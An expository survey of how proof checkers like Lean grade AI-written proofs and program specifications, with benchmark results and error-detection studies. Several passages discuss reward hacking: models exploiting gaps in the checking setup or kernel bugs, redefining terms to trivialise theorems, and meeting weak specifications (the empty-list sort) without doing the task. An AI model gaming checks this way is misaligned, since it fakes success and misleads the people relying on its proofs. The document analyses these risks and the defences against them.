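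The models started from explanations that people had written, which were probably mostly true. A model that writes its own explanation has more chances to invent facts. The low error rates therefore may not hold for other models or for explanations that a model wrote itself.

### Kernels, unfinished proofs and added axioms

An acceptance also depends on the correctness of the kernel, the small program that checks every proof regardless of what produced it. Only a mistake in the kernel can cause a false theorem to be accepted.

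In practice, users must also make sure that the whole proof reached the kernel and that nobody added convenient assumptions. The reference manual for Lean describes four increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The double check mark in the editor | Catches gaps in this theorem's own proof and bugs in tactics |
| A list of the axioms used | Catches gaps in earlier theorems, and added axioms |
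| Running the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparison with a trusted statement, in a sandbox, using several kernels | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that the kernels do not share |

The second check is necessary because the editor shows the double check mark even if an earlier theorem has no proof. Lean records every use of "sorry", the command that skips a proof, as an axiom called sorryAx, so the gap appears in the list of axioms. Every fact in an ordinary-language explanation is an axiom too, so the list is useful mainly for confirming that there are no other axioms.

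The manual groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with malicious ones and recommends the fourth check for them, because a model rewarded for acceptance may exploit a gap in the checking setup instead of proving the theorem. Even the fourth check assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernels do not all share a bug, and that the trusted statement means what its reader thinks it means.

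### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, which contained no "sorry", but the proof was wrong.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean users can define new types of object, and some definitions nest one type inside another. To process these, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel did not check what the user had put there. A suitably malformed entry produced a proof of "False", from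 which any theorem follows.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the corrected version, warns that the bug could also defeat the strictest check the manual describes.

The disproof also passed a second, independently written kernel, a week-old version of nanoda. That version did not have Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a few days earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

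Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, saw this as support for an old doubt. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for mistakes, so his result does not fully resolve Paulson's doubt, but it suggests that a second kernel is worth having. A second kernel can still miss errors, however. The Lean Language Reference records another kernel bug that led to a proof of "False", which nanoda also accepted.

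The July bug undermined the idea that a proof from an untrusted source is safe once Lean and one other kernel have accepted it. But it was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An ordinary proof could not trigger it, because Lean's front end catches the malformed definition. An author had to write code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith.

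It matters even less for the explanation scores in the previous sections, which come from Isabelle and Z3. These programs can also have bugs, and Paulson mentions past ones in Isabelle. But a bad explanation is far more likely to pass because of a false premise or a bad translation than because of a bug.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so some circularity remains, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. A second version, written in Rust, reduces that risk. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written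 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### When the prover finds no proof

A rejection establishes much less than an acceptance. If a prover finds no proof, it has not shown that a counterexample exists.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every argument in first-order logic, whether it is valid. If an argument is valid, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it is invalid, the search may run forever, and at no point can an observer be sure that a proof isn't about to appear. Here is a small example:

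1. Everyone has an ancestor: ∀x ∃y Ancestor(y, x)
2. An ancestor of one's ancestor is also one's own ancestor: ∀x ∀y ∀z (Ancestor(x, y) ∧ Ancestor(y, z) → Ancestor(x, z))
3. So someone is their own ancestor: ∃x Ancestor(x, x)

The argument is invalid, because a chain of ancestors could go back forever without repeating. But every counterexample needs infinitely many people. With finitely many, the chain must eventually repeat someone, and line 2 then makes that person their own ancestor. A program that tries worlds with one person, then two, then three will therefore never find a counterexample, while one that searches for a proof can keep introducing new ancestors forever.

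Most photo captions are much easier than this, and the usual obstacles are practical, such as the timeouts and leftover syntax errors that Explanation-Refiner counts as failures.

*FaithformBench* (2026), which tests translations of mathematical reasoning, sets aside statements that do not compile. A prover then tries to prove each remaining statement and its negation. The result is "proved" if the prover succeeds with the statement, "refuted" if it succeeds with the negation, and "inconclusive" if it succeeds with neither.

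Proving a claim's negation to show that the claim is wrong works better for mathematics than for everyday explanations. "Alex is round, so Alex is kind" is invalid, but no prover can prove its negation, because logic alone doesn't determine whether Alex is kind. Such arguments need a solver that can find counterexamples, such as Z3.

### Verdicts that change between runs

A prover's verdict can change from one run to the next, even though the logical relation between premises and conclusion stays the same. In their 2026 study of agents playing a word game, Quan and colleagues note that the prover may return different results for the same theory, which they attribute to occasional randomness or inconsistencies in the system. For example, a proof that takes close to the time limit might succeed on one run and fail on the next.

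The system decides by majority vote, repeating the proof attempt until one of three outcomes (valid, invalid or syntax error) has occurred twice, which takes at most four runs. "Invalid" includes every case where the prover finds no proof. In the game, that label suggests that a player's description doesn't fit the agent's own word, so a prover timeout could make the agent suspect an innocent player.

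Voting makes the verdicts more stable, but it treats success and failure as equally informative. A single proof checked by Isabelle shows that a theory is valid, however many other attempts fail. Suppose that a theory is valid and that each of three runs independently has a 40% chance of finding a proof and otherwise returns "invalid". A majority vote is then right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Accepting the theory if any of the three runs finds a proof would be right 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784).

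### How much rejections lower the score

If the translations are faithful, the checker never accepts an invalid explanation but sometimes rejects a valid one. The share it accepts is then

share accepted = share valid × share of valid explanations that it manages to prove

If 60% of a model's explanations are valid and the system proves 80% of those, the score is 48%. The score is a lower limit on the share of explanations that are valid, but not on the share that are good, because false and trivial explanations can pass.

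Reporting undecided cases separately would show how large the gap could be. Suppose the system proves 48 of 100 explanations, finds counterexamples to 30 and cannot decide 22. Then between 48% and 70% are valid. Leaving out the undecided cases would give 62% (48 of 78), which is right only if the undecided explanations are valid as often as the others. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) leaves out queries on which Z3 exceeds 30 seconds, but this hardly matters because it affected only 0.4% of the items in one of three datasets.

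The loss can also differ between models, which is a more serious problem for a benchmark. Suppose a second model writes valid explanations 70% of the time, but in longer sentences that are harder for the system to handle, so the system proves only half of the valid explanations. The second model would score 35% and rank below the first, although its explanations are valid more often.

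## Benchmarks whose tasks are formal from the start

Explanation-Refiner and VeriCoT have to translate new sentences for every answer they score. A benchmark can avoid this if experts write each theorem in Lean and the model writes its proof in Lean, because Lean can then check the proof exactly as written. The experts can still misstate a theorem, but every model works from the same statement, so one correction fixes the task for all of them.

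Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, has this design. In one of its examples, the task is to show that some bounded continuous function on the positive numbers tends to 0 even though no positive power of it has a finite integral. The model receives the problem in English and in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proof. One model chose f(x) = 1/log(x + 2) and argued roughly as follows:

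1. The function is continuous, never exceeds 1/log 2, and tends to 0 as x grows.
2. For any p > 0 and any x > 2, log(x + 2)ᵖ ≤ (2p)ᵖ · x, because logarithms grow very slowly.
3. Therefore f(x)ᵖ ≥ 1/((2p)ᵖ · x). The integral of 1/x from 2 to infinity is infinite, so the integral of fᵖ is infinite too.

The Lean proof has 66 lines. Lean would have accepted any other suitable function with a correct proof, so the graders don't need a reference answer.

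Two newer benchmarks apply the same design to harder mathematics. For *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) chose theorems that need definitions and lemmas missing from Lean's library. The theorems come from 24 advanced sources, mostly university course notes. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied.

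| | ProofBench | AutoformBench | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored tasks | 100 | 341 | 68 |
| Access to the tasks | Private, plus 100 public ones | Public | Public |
| Limit per task | 40 turns | $200 | $300 and 72 hours |
| Best published score | 100%, four systems (October 2026) | 82%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | 3%, GPT-6 Astra (first run, September 2026) |

### Getting the statement right

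All three benchmarks rely on people to check the statements. For ProofBench, described in *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), six experienced Lean users wrote the statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. For AutoformBench, experts with at least PhD-level training wrote the statements. An independent expert then checked them, and Arnal and colleagues also checked them with help from language models.

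Fifty of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős come from an open collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed them. Epoch AI warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

Older benchmarks show why this effort is worthwhile. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same benchmarks, found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples. Other defects came from the source. One problem asks for whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source had swapped x and u, giving the false claim x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.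 For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the original equation and give u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3.

If a formalisation mistake makes a theorem false, no model can prove it, so every model's score is lower. Other mistakes raise scores by making the problem easier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an exercise that requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version omits the second part. *CAM-Bench* (2026), which covers applied mathematics, warns that a formalisation can also replace an exercise with a similar theorem that is easier to prove.

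A misstatement matters even more for an open problem, because an easy disproof of the wrong statement could look like a breakthrough. Publishing the tasks helps, since any mathematician can inspect them. ProofBench keeps its scored problems private to keep them out of training data, so few outsiders can look for mistakes. However, four systems have proved all 100 theorems, which is good evidence that none is false, though some could still be easier than intended.

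### Tools, turns and money

A model rarely writes a long Lean proof correctly on the first attempt. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 230 of their tasks. It solved 6 without tools or a chance to revise, and 163 with tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3 without tools or revision and 148 with tools.

Feedback from Lean explains most of this difference. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and 44 without the search tool for Lean's library. When Arnal and colleagues removed both ways of running Lean code, the model solved 4. These benchmarks therefore measure what a model can do when it has access to a proof checker. The model can write dozens of failed proofs before its final one, which is the only one scored.

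The limit on attempts also affects the scores. In ProofBench, a model has 40 turns to submit a proof, and each turn may include several tool calls. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16%, but Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs it submitted were correct. It usually kept working until it ran out of turns, so its score reflects its failure to stop and submit more than its mathematical ability.

A larger budget can also raise a score. AlephProver, a specialised system from the company Logical Intelligence, solved 99 of ProofBench's 100 problems with a limit of $75 per problem. The company then asked for a second run with a limit of $500, and AlephProver solved all 100. The last problem, from algebraic geometry, cost $113. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also solved all 100, at an average cost of 56 cents per problem.

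### All or nothing

None of the three benchmarks gives credit for an incomplete proof. This rule is particularly strict in AutoformBench, where a model has to fill every gap in a task to solve it. Of the 341 tasks, 111 contain more than one gap, and one contains 59. Averaged over nine models, the success rate was 66.4% on tasks with one gap and 32.5% on tasks with more than one.

A model could also try to cheat, for example by redefining a term to make the theorem trivial. AutoformBench and FrontierMath Erdős guard against this with Comparator, a program from Lean's developers that compares the submitted theorem and every definition it uses with a trusted copy. This is much like the strictest check in Lean's manual. AutoformBench also uses nanoda, the independent kernel, and runs on the version of Lean that fixed the July kernel bug.

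The rules still differ on native_decide, a Lean command that proves a statement by running compiled code. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. FrontierMath Erdős rejects these proofs. ProofBench used to reject them too, but Vals AI now accepts them because its instructions to the models had never forbidden the command. The change affected the results of seven models, by one problem each.

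For problems that were unsolved when the benchmark began, FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a model can still solve the task if the conjecture is false. A task would be impossible only if the conjecture could be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

### How much room the scores leave

ProofBench is saturated and can no longer separate the best models. In the March 2026 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 33.5%, and the next best scored 18.5%. By late October, three Claude models and AlephProver had reached 100%, and four more models had reached 99%. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the paper used 200 problems and a different version of the benchmark.

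AutoformBench can still distinguish between leading models. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 211 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201. All nine models tested solved 129 tasks, and none solved 59. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models with a perfect score on ProofBench, was not among the nine, so the best current result may be higher.

The difficult tasks are mostly those that require building a lot of missing theory, and the field of mathematics made little difference to difficulty. In GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than in the proofs that the benchmark grades.

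Each AutoformBench task includes the textbook's own proof, but this barely helped. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it. AutoformBench accepts any proof of the theorem, so a high score doesn't show that a model can faithfully formalise a given argument.

FrontierMath Erdős leaves models the most room to improve, although less than its first scores suggest. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the others settled none. The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. GPT-6 Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

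One of the three was a problem Erdős posed in 1931, the first on Bloom's website. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, the subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. The largest of the first n powers is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

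According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers. These solutions may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat them. Epoch AI can correct for this by dropping the problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

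The count of 68 includes conjectures that are not independent. Three of them concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so it could settle three tasks at once, more than GPT-6 Astra settled in the whole first run.

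A model can also find a proof and still score zero because it can't write it in Lean within the budget. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. Scores on open problems are therefore a lower limit on a model's mathematical ability.

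### An empty proof about sorting

Lean can also check proofs about programs. The formal statement is then a specification of what the program must do. A proof of correctness shows only that the program meets this specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

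A function that returns the empty list for every input satisfies this. An empty list has no two elements, so no two of them are out of order, and Lean accepts a very short proof. The proof is correct, but the function has thrown away the data. Adding one condition at a time rules out some wrong programs and lets others through:

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it | Its output for [3, 1, 2] |
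|---|---|---|
| In order | Return the empty list | [ ] |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only numbers from the input | Repeat the smallest number | [1, 1, 1] |
| In order, and containing each number as often as the input does | None | – |

Only the last specification leaves exactly one possible output for each input, which for this list is [1, 2, 3].

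A specification can also be impossible to meet. *WybeCoder* (2026) treats such specifications as errors in a benchmark, and on one benchmark it lets a model prove that no program could meet the specification. A third fault is that a specification can contain the answer. If the specification of a Fibonacci function includes the usual algorithm for computing Fibonacci numbers, a model can copy the algorithm into its program, and the proof becomes trivial.

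### Who writes the specification

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most benchmarks of verified programming supply the specification. The best current models do extremely well at the rest of the task. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in VeriContest. Three agents working in parallel took about 35 hours, and each proof cost about a dollar.

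A programmer who starts from a description in English has to write the specification too. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, test this with 161 short programming problems. Each problem has a reference specification that a person wrote and that the model can't see when it writes its own. The model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a specification in Lean from the English description.
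2. Prove that it is equivalent to the reference specification.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

Step 2 lets Lean grade the specification as well as the program. A model that specified sorting only as "the output is in order" would fail this step, because a function that always returns an empty list meets this specification but not the full one. The method depends on good reference specifications, which take time to write. Annotators spent about 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 reviewing it, or more than 100 hours in all. They avoided specifications that Lean could run as programs, so that models could not copy them.

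In 2025, no system that Thakur and colleagues tested completed all four steps on more than one of CLEVER's 161 problems. Problems with manageable specifications often had difficult correctness proofs, and a model had to do both. That result is now out of date, as *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which Claude Code solved nearly all of CLEVER. The same study found bugs in the benchmark's specifications, which may explain the few remaining failures.

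Miranda and colleagues built a harder test with 884 tasks. An agent receives a Python program with its comments and tests. It has to write a Lean version, state the theorems that make the program correct, and prove them. The skill score combines three figures between 0 and 1:

skill = (compiles × proved × matches)^(1/3)

"Compiles" measures whether Lean can read the file, "proved" measures how fully the theorems are proved, and "matches" measures how well they cover the theorems in a human-curated reference file. The overall score is the product of these three figures, so one low figure lowers it.

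| Agent | Compiles | Proved | Matches | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Two of the agents always produced files that Lean could read, but their theorems seldom covered what the reference theorems did. These models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, so the extra work of writing specifications isn't the only reason for the contrast with VeriContest.

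The "matches" figure is also less reliable than the other two, because it comes from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than from Lean. An agent could lose credit for choosing sensible theorems that differ from the reference. Many of the reference theorems also lacked complete proofs, which Miranda and colleagues track separately.

*VeriBench*, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's introduction to the benchmark, gives an example of how hard it is to state the right theorem. A function copies one list of bytes over another and must reject its input if the source is longer than the destination. The safety theorem is that whenever the function doesn't reject its input, the source fits. This rules out a function that always copies, but one that always rejects its input still satisfies the theorem. The specification therefore also needs a theorem that the function copies the source when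 it fits.

In *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), models wrote the specification, program and proof with no reference to match. A task counted as passed if the verification tool reported no errors, and each model judged for itself whether its work fitted the task description. The best model at the time passed only 9.4% of tasks, and weak specifications could have helped it pass.

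### Logic puzzles with computed answers

A program can also write the tasks itself. ProofWriter, the set of rule puzzles on which Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT, came about in this way. A program makes up facts and rules, works out what follows from them, and puts everything into simple English. A small puzzle in the same style might be:

- The cat is round.
- If something is round, then it is kind.
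- If something is kind, then it chases the dog.
- Question: does the cat chase the dog?

The program starts with the facts and applies every rule whose condition holds. The first round adds that the cat is kind, and the second adds that it chases the dog. A third round adds nothing, so the program stops with a complete list of the statements that follow from the facts and rules. The program can also make the puzzle harder by requiring more steps, and produce new puzzles that aren't in any model's training data.

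The answer to some questions depends on a convention. For example, the puzzle's facts and rules don't determine whether the cat is green. Under the "open world" convention, the answer is "unknown". Under the "closed world" convention, anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules is false, so the answer is "no". ProofWriter has versions with each convention, so a score means little unless it is reported with the convention used.

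The sentences in such puzzles are stiff and repetitive. ProverQA uses a theorem prover to build the logical structure and a language model to make the wording more natural. This brings back the translation problem, now from formulas into English, because the prover's answer is right for the English question only if the wording keeps the formulas' meaning.

Benchmarks like these usually grade only the final answer, although the solver could also supply the steps. A lucky guess therefore counts as much as a correct deduction. Some other benchmarks introduce errors into correct proofs to test whether a model detects them.

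### Thirty mathematicians and ten problems

First Proof, a non-profit project, tests AI systems on research mathematics without formalising anything. Its third round, in October, had ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages (First Proof, 2026). Five AI systems had 24 hours to write proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written each one.

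ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to GPT-6 Astra and checks the work, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

The grading took up to 60 working days of expert time for at most 50 solutions. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce. Organisers need experts again to grade every new set of answers, whereas anyone can run Lean on a new model's proofs.

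First Proof's referees assessed qualities that Lean does not check. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for their writing, although nearly all of them were correct. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, referees in the second round also judged novelty and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Lean can accept an unreadable proof, but it rejects a proof with even one small gap.

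Human graders can assess mathematics that is hard to state in Lean, but they can miss errors and may disagree about which ones are serious. How capable a model appears can depend greatly on the test. Kimi K3 solved 87% of ProofBench and 48% of AutoformBench, but every solution from the Kimi K3 system in First Proof had major errors. The First Proof problems were probably harder, and in the other two benchmarks Kimi K3 could check its proofs in Lean and fix errors before submitting.

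## Whether models can detect errors

Error detection means judging that a piece of reasoning is wrong, and ideally where. A model that can run Lean does not need to find its own mistakes, because Lean reports them. Finding them without Lean is a separate skill from writing or repairing proofs. A model could write good proofs and still miss flaws in someone else's, or it could recognize that a proof is wrong but be unable to repair it.

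A proof checker makes error detection easier to measure because researchers can compare a model's judgement of a proof with the checker's verdict. The model reads the proof and judges it without running the checker.

### Fallacies in ordinary English

In early tests, people had to decide which reasoning was correct. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise 232 kinds of logical fallacy. GPT-4 drafted examples of each kind, and experts revised them, then wrote a correct version of each with as few changes as possible. This produced 4,640 one-step arguments, half of them fallacious.

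One example is the argument that anyone with a pinna (the visible part of the ear) can hear, you have no pinna, and therefore you cannot hear. This is a fallacy because the first statement does not rule out hearing without a pinna. The corrected version changes the first statement to "anyone without a pinna cannot hear", which makes the argument valid even though the new statement is false of birds.

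GPT-4 judged 87.7% of the arguments correctly. Most other models scored between 60% and 80%, and guessing would give 50%. Even at GPT-4's rate, mistakes would add up quickly over a long chain of reasoning.

Only 24 of the 232 kinds of fallacy are formal, meaning that they break a rule of logic. The others depend on content, such as an ambiguous word or an irrelevant premise, and a proof checker could not easily label them. Most of the models tested, all of them now long out of date, did worse on the formal kinds. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 74% on those and 88% on the rest.

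### 250 pairs of Lean proofs

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), who were interested in training, used Lean for the answer key in *FormalRewardBench*. When Lean provides the training feedback, a proof that fails at the last step gets the same verdict as complete nonsense, so the model learns nothing from nearly succeeding. A second model that judges the quality of proofs might give more useful feedback, but only if it can at least tell a correct proof from an incorrect one.

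Each of the benchmark's 250 items pairs a correct proof of a theorem with an incorrect one. The theorems come from miniF2F, a collection of 488 olympiad-level problems in Lean, and the correct proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model that specialises in Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to produce the incorrect proofs, in five ways:

- **Minimal change.** Claude altered one small detail of a correct proof. For example, Lean can derive a < c from a < b and b < c, but the proof fails if it cites those two facts in the wrong order.
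- **Misleading comments.** Claude took failed proofs by specialised provers and added comments that defended the reasoning.
- **Python code.** Claude wrote a Python program where the task required a Lean proof.
- **Forced mistakes.** Claude wrote a proof with a typical error, such as citing 0 + n = n to prove n + 0 = n.
- **Verbose proofs.** Claude wrote a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

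Claude wrote three candidates for each theorem and method. Each candidate had to parse in Lean but fail as a proof, and another filter removed candidates with superficial errors, such as a stray symbol. The Lean checks did not apply to the Python programs. Ulusan and colleagues then drew 50 pairs at random from each category and read ten of them.

Lean's check is useful even for simple proofs. The paper illustrates the verbose category with a short proof of n + 0 = n and marks the last step as an error, but that step calls a linear arithmetic tactic that should prove the statement easily. Lean would have caught this kind of mislabeling in the benchmark itself.

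Ulusan and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the single-proof test, the model scores a correct and an incorrect proof separately and has to give the correct one a higher score. In the pair test, it sees both proofs and picks one, then picks again with the order reversed, and must be right both times. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both, with 70.1% on single proofs and 59.8% on pairs. Specialised provers did far worse. Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, the best of them on pairs, scored 36.4% on single proofs and 24.4% on pairs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 13.7% and 9.4%.

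Claude's true scores may be slightly lower than published. Its results by category add up to 164 and 140 correct answers, or 65.6% and 56.0% of the 250 pairs. The published percentages match those counts divided by 234, so 16 pairs were probably left out of the calculation.

### What a guess would score

A model that picked at random in the pair test would be right in both orders 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A model that always picked the first proof would score 0%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so its low score mostly reflects a preference for the first proof.

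A score above 25% does not guarantee that a model can detect errors, either. Suppose a model always preferred the proof with more commas, and commas had nothing to do with correctness. It would pick the same proof in both orders and score about 50%.

In the single-proof test, random guessing would be right 50% of the time if there were no ties, but ties count as wrong, so the chance level is lower. A model that gave each proof a random whole number from 1 to 10 would tie 10% of the time and be right 45% of the time. A model that gave every proof the same score would get 0%. This probably explains why Skywork-Critic-8B, a model trained to compare answers, scored 0% on single proofs but 22% on pairs.

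Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models perform at or below the level of guessing. This is true if guessing gives 50%. But on pairs, 17 of the 26 models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, several of them only slightly.

They also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% on pairs while giving the same answer in both orders 98.4% of the time, and they take this to mean that it consistently chose the wrong proof. But a model that always chose the wrong proof would have to tell the two apart perfectly. Qwen more likely gave no usable answer, which the scoring counted as wrong.

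The Python category inflates some scores because a model only has to notice that a program is not a Lean proof. The table shows the pair test results with and without the Python category, calculated from the published scores for each category.

| Model | Type | All 250 pairs | Without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 42.8% | 39.5% |
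| GPT-5.2 | General | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| Selene-1-70B | Trained to judge answers | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| LMUnit-72B | Trained to judge answers | 36.8% | 22.5% |
| CompassJudger-14B | Trained to judge answers | 35.2% | 19.0% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | Trained to write proofs | 24.4% | 19.0% |

With 200 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 19% to 31%. Of the models in the table that specialise in judging or proving, only Selene scored above that range, and just barely.

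Claude's lead is harder to interpret because Claude also wrote the errors. In the forced-mistake and verbose categories, Claude wrote the incorrect proof and DeepSeek's prover wrote the correct one, so a judge could do well by recognizing which model wrote each proof. The minimal-change category avoids this problem because its two proofs are almost identical. Claude did worst in that category, scoring 46% on pairs and 52% on single proofs.

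### Does skill at proving carry over to judging?

Ulusan and colleagues argue that specialised provers write good proofs but judge them badly, while models trained to judge answers are better at judging proofs, despite having no special training in Lean. The researchers suggest that provers learn mainly from correct proofs and so never learn to recognise faulty ones.

The comparison between judge models and provers is weaker than it looks. Much of the judge models' lead comes from the Python category, and without it CompassJudger-14B and Gödel-Prover-V2-32B have the same score. The provers may also have lost some of their general ability to follow instructions during training, which would make them bad at comparing any two texts. Some published figures also conflict. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4% on pairs overall, but its category scores imply 23.6%.

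A fairer test would give the same general models both tasks. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) did this with university-level proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Experts, rather than a proof checker, labelled 888 model-written proofs as valid or invalid. The table shows how well some of the models wrote proofs for undergraduate problems and how well they judged the labelled proofs.

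| Model | Score for own proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Kong and colleagues also compared proving and judging on 31 harder problems that appeared in both tasks, this time requiring the judge to give sound reasons as well as the right verdict. The models that were better at proving were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.784, where 1 would mean an identical ranking) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.492). These two effects largely cancelled out in the overall judging score, which had a correlation of only 0.214 with proving.

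Skill at proving therefore seems to help models find errors, but it often comes with excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault. The correlations are rough, since they come from only eleven entries, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different levels of effort. Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception, because it was good at proving but accepted most invalid proofs.

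As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published FormalRewardBench scores for models released in 2026. Kong and colleagues tested newer models than the original study did, but stronger ones have since replaced several of those.

### Predicting Lean's verdict on real attempts

Small models trained to detect errors in Lean proofs can do so fairly well. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4.84 million Lean programs, some from the proof-repair dataset APRIL, along with Lean's verdicts and messages. They tested the models on 68,932 real attempts by three specialised provers.

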